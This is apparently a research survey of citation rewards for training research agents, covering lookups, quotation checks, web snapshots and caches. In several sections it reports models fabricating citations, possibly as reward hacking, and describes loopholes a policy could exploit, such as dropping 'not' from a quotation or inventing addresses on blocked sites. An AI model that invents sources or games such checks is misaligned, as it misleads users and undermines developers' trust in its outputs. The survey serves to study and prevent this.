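Training can reward a model for citing sources that exist, but counting citations is not enough. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The average number of citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61. Every case name they extracted from a sample of the trained model's answers passed a format check, which tests whether details such as the volume, year and page are plausible. A reward based on this check would have accepted them all, even though the check can't show whether a case exists.

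The most common way to check that a cited source exists is to look it up in the citation store. Shao and colleagues reward the share of identifiers that resolve, and Zhu and colleagues base 40% of their citation reward on a similar share. The lookup is exact and takes almost no compute, but any retrieved page passes, such as the page about fishing permits on Lake Orrin, even if it doesn't support the claim.

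Zhu and colleagues penalize such a page in the other 60%, which is the harmonic mean of the joint support from all the sources and the share of sources that support the claim individually. If the agent cites the survey and the permits page together, the joint support is 1 and the share is 1/2, so the harmonic mean is 0.67. Citing the survey alone would score 1.

A share-based reward also penalizes a single invented reference only slightly. Citations account for 15% of the total reward in this system, so one invented reference among fifty lowers the total by only 0.0012 through the lookup. *AgentCPM-Report* instead sets the citation score to zero if any citation is invented, so ten invented citations are penalized no more than one. Early in training, every rollout may contain an invented reference. The policy would then learn nothing from this penalty, whereas a share-based reward would still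 encourage it to invent fewer.

A lookup can also check quotations. Wang, Ma and Ni (2026), in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, trained an agent to judge medical claims using PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Each piece of evidence in the agent's report gives a paper's PubMed number and a sentence quoted from its abstract. A program flags the evidence if the number is not among the papers the agent retrieved, or if less than 85% of the quotation's words appear in the abstract in the same order. It subtracts the share of evidence flagged from the reward, in which a correct verdict is worth 1.

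With Qwen3.5-4B, training on the full reward reduced flagged items by about one for every five reports. Rewarding only the verdict reduced them much less. The full reward raised accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, from 80.1% to 90.1%, but the verdict reward alone raised it to 89.0%. The gap was larger on a second dataset that the agent had not trained on, where accuracy was 77.4% with the full reward and 72.2% with the verdict reward. Other parts of the full reward, which encourage relevant evidence and better searches, may explain some of that gap.

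This system ensures that the cited paper exists, but its quotation rule tolerates small changes, including some that reverse the meaning. If the agent copies "The drug did not reduce mortality" without "not", the remaining words still appear in the right order, so the quotation gets a perfect match.

### Choosing only from retrieved papers

Requiring an agent to select a paper it has retrieved, rather than write a reference itself, also prevents it from inventing sources. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this rule when it gave a model a passage from a scientific paper with one citation removed and asked it to find the missing source. The model could take up to five actions, such as searching the Semantic Scholar database or inspecting a paper.

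The reward was 1 if the model chose the paper that the original author had cited, and 0 otherwise. After GRPO on 350 passages, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 299 newer passages rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7% under the same conditions, and the much larger open model Gemma 4 31B scored 72.0%. On 143 biomedical passages, a field absent from the training data, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%.

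Because the model can choose only what it has retrieved, accuracy is the product of two rates:

| Model | Retrieved the right paper (%) | Chose it once retrieved (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.6 | 84.2 | 49.4 |
| After training | 68.1 | 87.7 | 59.8 |

Better searching alone would have raised accuracy to 57.4%, so it explains about three quarters of the gain. This result is useful for reward design because the reward had no term for searching. Choi and colleagues did not compare GRPO with supervised training on successful searches, which might have worked equally well.

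The rule guaranteed, both before and after training, that every cited paper existed, yet the trained model still missed the right paper on 40% of the passages. In most of those cases it had never retrieved the paper, so any choice counted as wrong. The reward also ignores whether the chosen paper supports the passage. Another paper that supports it equally well earns nothing, while the paper the author cited earns 1 even if the author cited it carelessly. The passages were also somewhat easier than ordinary research, because Choi and colleagues kept only those whose missing source a simple search could find.

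### Penalizing markers that point to nothing

When a model is given a few numbered passages, a program can detect an invalid citation by its number. For example, a citation to a fourth passage is invalid if there are only three. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, trained six small models to answer in English and Hindi, and gave such citations a weight of −10, the heaviest in the reward, compared with +5 for a correct citation and −5 for a wrong one.

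The penalty could reduce hallucinations only slightly, because after supervised training on cited answers the measured hallucination rate was already 0.0% for four of the six models and at most 1.4% for the other two. Reinforcement learning then left nearly all the scores unchanged. If the models had already stopped writing invalid markers, the penalty would have been the same for every rollout.

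Valid markers did not make the answers reliable. Pandya defines the hallucination rate as the share of responses with unsupported claims, but three of the models with a rate of zero scored only 0.08 to 0.10 out of 1 on factual consistency. A rate of zero probably shows that the markers were valid rather than that the claims were supported. LLaMA-3.2-1B reached zero in English without citing anything, and so produced no invalid markers. The bonus for correct citations could not correct this, because it has no effect when none of the rollouts cites anything.

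### Checking live links during training

A training program could also run a test like urlhealth on every link in a rollout. Rao and colleagues used urlhealth only to repair answers, so their results do not show what a policy would learn from such a test. The test would catch dead links, which a lookup in the citation store can miss if the stored search result is outdated. But it would pass any page that opens, whether or not the agent had read it, while the lookup at least requires the agent to have retrieved the source.

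The developer would also have to decide how to score blocked pages. If they count as valid, the agent can earn the reward by inventing addresses on publishers' sites that block automated visitors. If they count as invalid, the agent loses reward for citing real journal articles and may learn to prefer sites that are easier to open. The effect would differ by subject, since 10 to 22% of the ExpertQA links on chemistry returned a 403, compared with 3 to 9% on law. Leaving blocked links out of the score avoids penalizing journal citations, but invented references on those sites would also go unpenalized. Looking up blocked references in a catalogue of publications would be a better test than trying to open the pages again.

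## Whether training encourages invented references

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that commercial systems fabricated 3 to 13% of their links, even though they could search the web. The audit could not establish why. A model may invent a reference because it cannot recall a real one, or because its training rewarded answers that looked well sourced. Better search should help with poor recall, but developers would have to change the reward to fix the second problem.

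### Failed recall or a misplaced reward

Models reproduce a text more accurately if it appeared often in their training data. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, the accuracy of the details rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word. Poor recall may therefore explain some invented references, but not necessarily all of them.

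But a model that can't remember a source could also leave it out. Niimi instructed GPT-4.1 to leave a field blank if it was unsure, and the model still invented co-authors, volumes and page numbers. According to the reward explanation, models invent references because an evaluator who never looks up sources will rate an invented reference as highly as a real one. A model trained on such ratings gets a higher reward for inventing a reference than for reporting that it has none. If this is right, fabrication should rise during training, especially when users ask for sources, even if the model's memory stays the same.

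Both explanations can be true. Poor recall may determine which references are wrong, while the reward determines whether the model writes them at all.

### What evaluators prefer when they don't check

The reward explanation holds only if evaluators favor citations they haven't checked. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by two anonymous models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win, with about 23% higher odds for each unit of citation count on the study's normalized scale (coefficient 0.209).

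For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters favored both almost equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues emphasize, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. The three most successful models were reasoning models, which cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, so models didn't need to cite more to win. The irrelevant citations led to pages that a program could open and read, so the votes don't show how people respond to invented ones.

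Judge models respond to invented citations. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three judge models pairs of answers to factual questions. In one test, the wrong answer contained invented citations and academic jargon, while the correct answer was plain. In another, the wrong answer sounded confident and the correct one hesitant. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

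| Judge | Invented citations (%) | Invented citations, with a warning (%) | Confident wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 92.8 |

Both tests used questions from TruthfulQA, so ignorance of the facts can't explain most of the errors in the first column. Warning the judge in advance not to be swayed by signs of authority corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors. Asking Claude to review its verdict afterwards corrected only 28. Claude typically recognized that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased.

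A reward from such a judge would therefore sometimes favor an answer with an invented reference over a correct answer without one. This makes it plausible that training encourages invented references, but it doesn't show that any developer's training had this effect.

### Asking for citations before and after training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the explanation on released models, pre-registering the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any answers. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each domain, 100 questions concern well-known sources, 100 concern obscure ones with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 ask for something that no source contains.

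Twelve open models answered every question without a search tool. They came from three families, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and three versions from successive stages of post-training. Each model received four versions of every question: a neutral one, one that asked for at least two citations, one that asked for a long answer but did not mention sources, and one with a note that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained any invented citation, so an answer without citations counted as clean.

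The table gives the estimated share of fabricated answers. Naboulsi later added three more models, for a total of fifteen.

| Models | Neutral question (%) | Citations requested (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, from the original twelve | 9.0 | 0.8 | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, from the original twelve | 34.2 | 73.7 | +39.5 |
| Base, from all fifteen | 11.9 | 10.1 | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, from all fifteen | 35.2 | 74.9 | +39.8 |

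Asking for sources raised fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models, by 47.8 points with twelve models and 41.5 with fifteen. The rise in the post-trained models is the more reliable part of this result. The original base models mostly stopped citing when asked for sources, so their low fabrication rate doesn't show that they cite accurately. The added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained one, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

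Longer answers alone can't explain why asking for citations increased fabrication in post-trained models, because it produced 28.4 points more fabrication than asking for a long answer. Under the original analysis plan, which treated any citation confirmed by a database lookup as real, the difference was 12.6 points. Naboulsi found that 8 of 20 such citations were invented, and had a judge model re-examine the ones that could change the result.

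The control doesn't rule out an effect from the number of citations. If half of a model's citations are invented and the errors are independent, 50% of answers with one citation will count as fabricated, but 75% of answers with two will. With fifteen models, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio for the main effect from 6.75 to 2.28. Much of the effect therefore comes from citing more, though the adjustment can't cleanly separate this from the request's other effects because the request changes how much a model cites.

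### The rise during post-training

On questions about obscure sources, the share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final versions. Most of the increase came early in training, as the table shows for all questions. The middle column averages Naboulsi's figures for the three model families.

| Stage | Answers with a citation (%) | Odds of fabrication, relative to base |
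|---|---|---|
| Base | 15 | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61 | 10.0 |
| After preference training | 80 | 17.1 |
| Final version | 80 | 17.0 |

In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. The largest increase came at this stage, so reward could not have caused it, unless developers had chosen the examples because they looked well sourced. Preference training, which does favor some answers over others, may have added to the increase. The last stage added nothing, although for two of the families it was reinforcement learning. That training rewarded answers that a program could verify, so it probably did little to encourage invented sources.

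Fabrication did not rise significantly more steeply for obscure sources than for well-known ones. Naboulsi had predicted that it would, because obscure sources are real but the model probably can't recall them. With twelve models, the odds of fabrication grew 9% more per stage for obscure sources, with a confidence interval from −2% to 21%. With fifteen, they grew 7% less, with an interval from −14% to 1%. The fifteen-model test had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size.

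This failed prediction does little to distinguish between the two explanations. An evaluator who doesn't check sources would reward an invented reference equally whether the real source was famous, obscure or nonexistent, so the reward explanation is also consistent with a broad rise in fabrication. If post-training only made models cite more, poor recall alone should have caused more fabrication for obscure sources than for famous ones.

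Naboulsi also tested which model's answers a superficial reward would favor. He trained a small preference model on answers from two of the families, scoring them only on the number of citations, their format, and whether the author names and journals looked plausible. Across 3,600 pairs of answers from the third family, it chose the post-trained model's answer over the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, close to chance, so the preference model was rewarding the number of citations and not how convincing they looked. The test does not show what the actual rewards for these models favored.

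One result counts against the simplest form of the recall explanation. Naboulsi trained a classifier on the internal activations of one 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations. Given a real and an invented citation from new questions, the classifier ranked them correctly 88.6% of the time, and question difficulty explained almost none of this accuracy. So the model's activations contained some information about which references were invented, even though the model still wrote them. A second classifier, trained to separate true statements from false ones, did no better than chance on citations.

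### "Possibly, but not proven"

Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven" to the question of whether invented citations are reward hacking. The main objection is that post-trained models may simply follow instructions better. A model that obeys a request for two citations, but has no means of finding them, will invent some even if no reward favored invention. The stage results fit this objection well, because fabrication rose most when the models learned to follow instructions by imitation. The version that permitted uncertainty also fits, since it cut the share of answers with a citation from 68% to 32% across all twelve models.

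The measurements also have weaknesses. A judge model with web search classified most of the doubtful cases, and Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to validate it. In a sample of 150 citations, the judge detected 78% of the invented ones, and about a fifth of its "fabricated" verdicts were wrong.

The judge also became less reliable during data collection. After the first 16,500 of its 31,980 verdicts, the share made without any recorded checking rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share of "fabricated" verdicts rose from 37% to 49%. The judge later resumed checking, but the share of "fabricated" verdicts stayed high, at 50%. The mix of citations had hardly changed, so the judge had probably become stricter.

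A stricter judge distorts the comparisons only if it treats some prompts or training stages differently from others. Naboulsi found no clear sign of this when comparing periods or when the judge re-examined 500 of the same citations, though the re-examination was too small to detect modest differences. The absolute rates are therefore uncertain, but the judge is unlikely to explain a gap of over 40 points between base and post-trained models.

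### Newer models cite more

Developers now often train models with search tools and reward them for using sources. This could teach models to keep citing even when they can't search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) proposes this explanation after comparing four older open models with their successors, all without search, on 90 research-level mathematics problems. The newer models mentioned 5.6 times as many references per response and invented 5.0 times as many. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, averaged 57.8 mentions and 11.6 invented references per response, compared with 4.9 and 0.5 for DeepSeek R1.

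From the older to the newer model, the share of references that were invented rose in two pairs, stayed about the same in one and fell in the last. This pattern fits a habit of citing more closely than it fits a preference for inventing references, but the models also differ in size, data and training methods, so *ResearchMath-14K* presents the explanation as a hypothesis.

Post-training may also reduce fabrication. In a comparison of several commercial models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found the lowest fabrication rates in GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which also gave far fewer citations than the others. Their post-training may have taught them to cite only when confident, though differences in training data could also matter.

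### A reward that counts citations

Sahoo and Shenk trained a legal model that learned to cite about eleven times as often per answer. They gave citations a weight of 1.0 in the reward, legal terms 0.7 and length 0.3, and did not reward correctness. The average answer also grew from 107 to 193 words, but the model still cited about six times as often per word, so longer answers explain only part of the increase.

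After training, only 10.9% of the model's answers ended with the required yes or no, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most answers had grown to the 256-token limit, which probably cut off the final line. A larger limit might have prevented much of this damage, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding citations.

Every case name passed the format check, but the check is very weak because it accepts a bare name if each party has at least three letters. The sample of 84 answers contained 12 case names, 8 of them distinct. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Others looked wrong only because the program had shortened them. For example, "Shoe v. Washington" is probably *International Shoe v. Washington*, a real case.

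The experiment shows that rewarding the number of citations can quickly increase it. Nobody looked the names up in a case database, so the experiment does not show how many cases were invented or whether their share rose. Sahoo and Shenk propose counting only citations that a case-law database confirms, but did not train a model with that reward.

### Changing the reward during training

To settle the question, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare how often they invent references. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide a template. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the reward

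$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is a judge model's score for the content, and $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature, such as praising itself, and 0 otherwise. Because they recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the model began to pursue the bonus at the expense of content. On medical questions, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 for one trained on the clean reward alone.

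They did not test citations, but the same design would work with three rewards:

| Reward | Expected result if unchecked rewards cause fabrication |
|---|---|
| Content only | Serves as the baseline |
| Content plus a bonus for citations, without a lookup | More invented references than the baseline |
| Content plus a bonus only for citations found in a catalogue | No more invented references than the baseline, and perhaps fewer |

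All the runs would start from the same post-trained model and use the same questions, so differences in recall or earlier instruction training could not explain a gap between them. If both bonuses increased fabrication equally, the cause would more likely be a general habit of citing than the missing lookup. The researchers would have to measure the share of citations that are invented as well as the number of invented references per answer, since a model can raise that number just by citing more. They should also test the models with and without a search tool, because a habit of citing that does little harm with search may lead a model to invent references without it.

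A finding of no difference would need careful interpretation. In two of Wang and colleagues' eight combinations of feature and dataset, the model never learned to pursue the bonus, and they suspect this was because the feature was too rare in its ordinary answers. In the other six, learning took between 68 and 478 steps. Rarity should be less of a problem with invented references, since Naboulsi's post-trained models already produced them in about a third of their answers to neutral questions.

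## Fixed web snapshots and document caches

To compare two citation rewards, researchers need each reward to give the same report the same score every time. Rewards computed from live web pages can't guarantee this, because the sources may change after the agent has read them. Saving the sources solves much of the problem, but the agent then trains on a smaller and older web than the one its users have.

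### One report, two scores

Suppose a report makes four claims, each with its own link. A checker opens the links and computes 0.6 times the average F1 plus 0.4 times the share of links that open. Shao and colleagues use the same formula but look up saved passages instead of opening links.

| Source | 1 March | 1 June | F1 in March | F1 in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water board's survey | Gives the lake's loss as 18% | Now gives it as 16% | 1 | 0 |
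| Newspaper article | Supports the claim | Deleted | 1 | 0 |
| Journal article | Supports the claim | Site blocks the checker | 1 | 0 |
| Town council's page | Supports the claim | Unchanged | 1 | 1 |

The report scores 1 in March. In June the average F1 is 0.25 and half the links still open, so the score is $0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, although the report has not changed.

The audit of deployed systems in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that links die. Search results change too. Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice and compared the top ten results. On average, 7.67 of the ten results were the same when the second query followed almost immediately, and 6.01 were the same when it came a week later. An agent that repeats a search may therefore read and cite different pages.

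GRPO removes some of this noise, since it compares rollouts that the checker scores at about the same time. If a page has changed for all of them, they all lose the same amount. But a timeout may affect only one rollout. If the others have equal rewards, GRPO magnifies even a small loss, and the policy becomes less likely to write that report even though nothing was wrong with it.

### Saving the passages the agent saw

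The simplest remedy is a citation store like DR Tulu's, which lets the checker read the saved passage instead of opening the link. If a newspaper later deletes the cited article, the score stays the same.

A store also makes it possible to test whether the agent had evidence for what it wrote. In *PANINI-DR*, Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) give an agent credit for a correct answer, even one from memory, only if a program can recover the answer from the evidence the agent saved. Evidence can contain an answer without supporting it, so they test support separately.

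The main weakness is that a passage may be too short. A search extract might mention that sediment has reduced Lake Orrin's capacity, while the figure of 18% comes three paragraphs later. If the agent cites the extract for the figure, the checker will reject the citation, even though a reader who opened the page would accept it. A short passage can also lead the checker to accept a misleading claim, for example if the passage leaves out the next sentence, which limits the 18% to the northern basin.

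In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how often short extracts omit the answer. Their search tool returns the first 512 tokens of each document, and the documents average about 5,200 words. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one extract still contains the answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could also open whole documents.

Short extracts also lead models to write fewer supported claims. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied how much of each retrieved paper a small model could read while writing a cited brief on a laptop. An entailment classifier found 45% of the cited claims supported when the model saw 400 characters per paper and 58% when it saw 1,500. A second classifier found a similar increase. The longer extracts often continued past the abstract, so the gain may come partly from the content of the added text and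 not just its length.

Developers also have to decide what the checker does when the source text is missing. In an evaluation on genetic diseases, Shao and colleagues instructed the judge to accept a claim if only the source's title was available and it suggested that the paper was relevant. If the page contained only an error message, the judge gave no verdict. The judge read saved snippets for DR Tulu, but for products that cite only links it read text scraped afterwards. Any difference between DR Tulu's scores and those of the other products could therefore come partly from the text the judge read rather than from the agents.

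### Caching whole pages by address and time

A page cache lets the checker read the full text of the pages an agent opened. The first time a rollout opens an address, the program downloads the page and stores its text with the address and the time. Later requests for that address return the stored copy, and the checker reads the same copy. The time is necessary because one address can have several versions. If an agent read the March version of a survey, the checker should use that version, even if another run has since saved one from June.

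The judge now has to find the fact in a long page, which may make it less accurate. If the first download fails temporarily and the program caches the error, every later rollout will get that error. The cache also covers only pages that earlier rollouts opened. As the policy learns to search differently, the program will have to fetch the new pages it requests from the live web. Search results need their own cache for the same reason.

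DR Tulu's software caches repeated queries, which Shao and colleagues describe as a way to make training more efficient, not to make rewards reproducible. Repeats were likely, since the 70-day run went through the training questions about 14.5 times. Even with the cache, the run depended on a live search account, which ran out of credit several times. Each time, the search tool returned only errors until the team refilled the account. Overall benchmark scores still improved between steps 1,000 and 1,900, despite one of these failures. The citation reward was off during those steps, so the run does not show how such failures would affect that reward.

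Two browsers can extract different text from the same page, which could hurt an agent trained with one and used with the other. DR Tulu trained with Crawl4AI, a free browser, but its main evaluation used Jina, a commercial one. When Shao and colleagues tested the trained agent with both, it averaged 66.0 with Crawl4AI and 65.5 with Jina, and no benchmark score differed by more than a point. Developers can therefore probably train with the cheaper browser. The result is weaker evidence about citations, because only ScholarQA scores them separately, and about 90% of the agent's tool calls there were paper searches, which don't use the browser. Both browsers also read the live web, so the test doesn't show how an agent trained on stored pages would perform.

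### Replacing the web with a closed corpus

With a closed corpus, the agent searches and reads only a fixed collection of documents. The checker reads the stored document that the agent cited, and no request can fail because a site is down.

DeepResearchGym, which Ning and colleagues released in 2025, offers two large collections:

- ClueWeb22-B comes from a 2022 crawl of about 10 billion pages. It contains roughly 200 million of the most visited pages, such as Wikipedia and major news sites. DeepResearchGym uses the 87 million or so that are in English.
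- The FineWeb snapshot dates from December 2024 and contains over 180 million English documents. It is more recent but includes more low-quality pages.

An agent uses two commands, search and fetch. Search takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents. It represents the query and every document as vectors of 1,024 numbers and finds the documents closest to the query. Searches take less than half a second, and the rankings stay the same from one run to the next. Fetch takes a web address and returns the page's text as it was when the crawler saved it, so a checker can use the same command months later to read what the agent read.

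The search program has to stay fixed along with the documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* contains 830 hard questions and 100,195 documents, with human labels for the documents that hold the evidence. When GPT-5 used keyword search, 71.8% of the documents it cited were labelled as evidence. Switching to vector search raised this share to 83.4%, and raised Claude Opus 4's share from 35.1% to 58.9%. Chen and colleagues used the same documents in both cases, so two teams that share a corpus can still get very different citation scores if they use different search programs.

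A corpus can also be small enough for a laptop. Chaganti started with 63 recent papers and added every paper they cite, making 1,062 documents, 656 of them with full text. The collection is identified by a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if even one character does. The agent writes a brief on the topic of one of the 63 papers, and the expected sources are the papers it cites. All of them are in the corpus, so Chaganti could trace each missing source to a particular step. The search found only 43% of the expected papers, and the agent cited over 90% of those.

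Fixing the documents and the search does not make a reward fully reproducible. The policy samples its text at random, so it may write a different report each time. The judge model can also change, as Naboulsi's did partway through data collection. To reproduce a score exactly, researchers would have to save the report and the judge's verdicts along with the sources.

### Old pages, missing pages and copyright

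A closed corpus becomes outdated. In November 2026, *CORE* (2026) still tested agents on a copy of Wikipedia from November 2023. A model trained in 2026 may have learned facts from 2025 that no page in ClueWeb22 contains. A citation reward based on that corpus would penalize the model for stating them and give it full credit for repeating the 2022 version.

A fixed corpus can include only pages that its builders managed to download. To build *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model find web pages with the evidence for each answer. They then dropped 137 of 1,142 questions (12%) because, for at least one page, o3 had invented the address or the download failed. The remaining questions therefore rely more on sites that are easy to copy.

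A small corpus also makes searching easier. When the team added documents from FineWeb, making the corpus almost 100 times as large, the open model Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the same vector search. The ranking of the agents and search programs changed little, so the small corpus may still be adequate for comparing them. *CORE* also tests agents on the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions, using a separate collection of 553 million web documents that was not built around those questions.

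*LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a program that searches the web for pages related to each training task and adds them to a local collection. The agent trains on this collection, so it works with real pages but avoids the delays and failures of the live web.

Copyright limits how researchers can share any of these collections, and they handle this in different ways. Users of ClueWeb22 must sign a licence that restricts it to research, while FineWeb is available immediately. Chaganti plans to release a list of the papers and a script that downloads them again. If an author has since revised or withdrawn a paper, the hash will show that the new copy differs, but it can't restore the old text. For *FVA-RAG*, Ravishankara (2025) saved search results for a set of factual questions but published only the sizes and hashes of the files, to avoid distributing other people's text. Anyone who already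 has the files can use the hashes to verify them, but the hashes don't help a researcher without the files repeat the experiment.

An agent may also come to depend on a web where every source opens. During training it would never encounter a deleted page, a paywall or a survey that has changed since the search engine indexed it, so it would have no reason to learn to replace such a source. And if every citation in every rollout resolves, the existence part of the reward is the same for every rollout and has no effect under GRPO. Even in such a corpus, sources may not support the claims that cite them. When Chaganti gave the model the expected papers directly, with 1,500 characters of each, the classifier found 42% of its cited claims unsupported.

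### From a snapshot to the live web

There appears to be no published test of whether a policy trained on a snapshot cites as accurately on the live web. The available evidence is about answer accuracy, and it is mixed.

The most controlled comparison is in *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which trained two copies of an agent for questions about images and text. The only difference in settings was that one copy searched a local Wikipedia corpus and the other searched Google. The copy trained with Google was 1.88 percentage points more accurate on average, but training with the local corpus was 13 times faster. Training covered the questions only once, so a longer run might widen or close the gap.

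Other comparisons conflict even on whether offline or live-web training is better. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that agents trained on static or simulated web data consistently did worse than those trained on the live web. In *SearchGym* (2026), an agent trained in an offline simulation beat one trained on the web by 3.9 points on GAIA and 17 points on xbench-DeepSearch. The agents compared came from different projects and were trained on different questions with different methods, so neither result isolates the effect of the snapshot.

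*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that trains on DeepResearchGym's ClueWeb22 collection and then switches to live search. The agent receives passages from the search tool and cannot open pages itself, so this design would not show how an agent handles pages that fail to load.

Ning and colleagues provide the closest evidence on citations. They ran agents on 1,000 questions with both commercial search and ClueWeb22-B, but did not train the agents on either.

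| Agent | Citation precision, commercial search (%) | Citation precision, ClueWeb22-B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 85.9 | 81.3 |

The averages are close, and the snapshot did not inflate the agents' citation scores. But scores for individual questions were only weakly correlated between the two settings. A snapshot may therefore be good enough for estimating an agent's average citation precision while giving quite different rewards for individual questions, and GRPO trains on those rewards.

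A direct test would train two copies of one policy, one on a snapshot and one on the live web, and compare their citations on the live web. It would have to save each page as the agent read it, because otherwise either agent would be penalized for citing a page that disappeared before the check.
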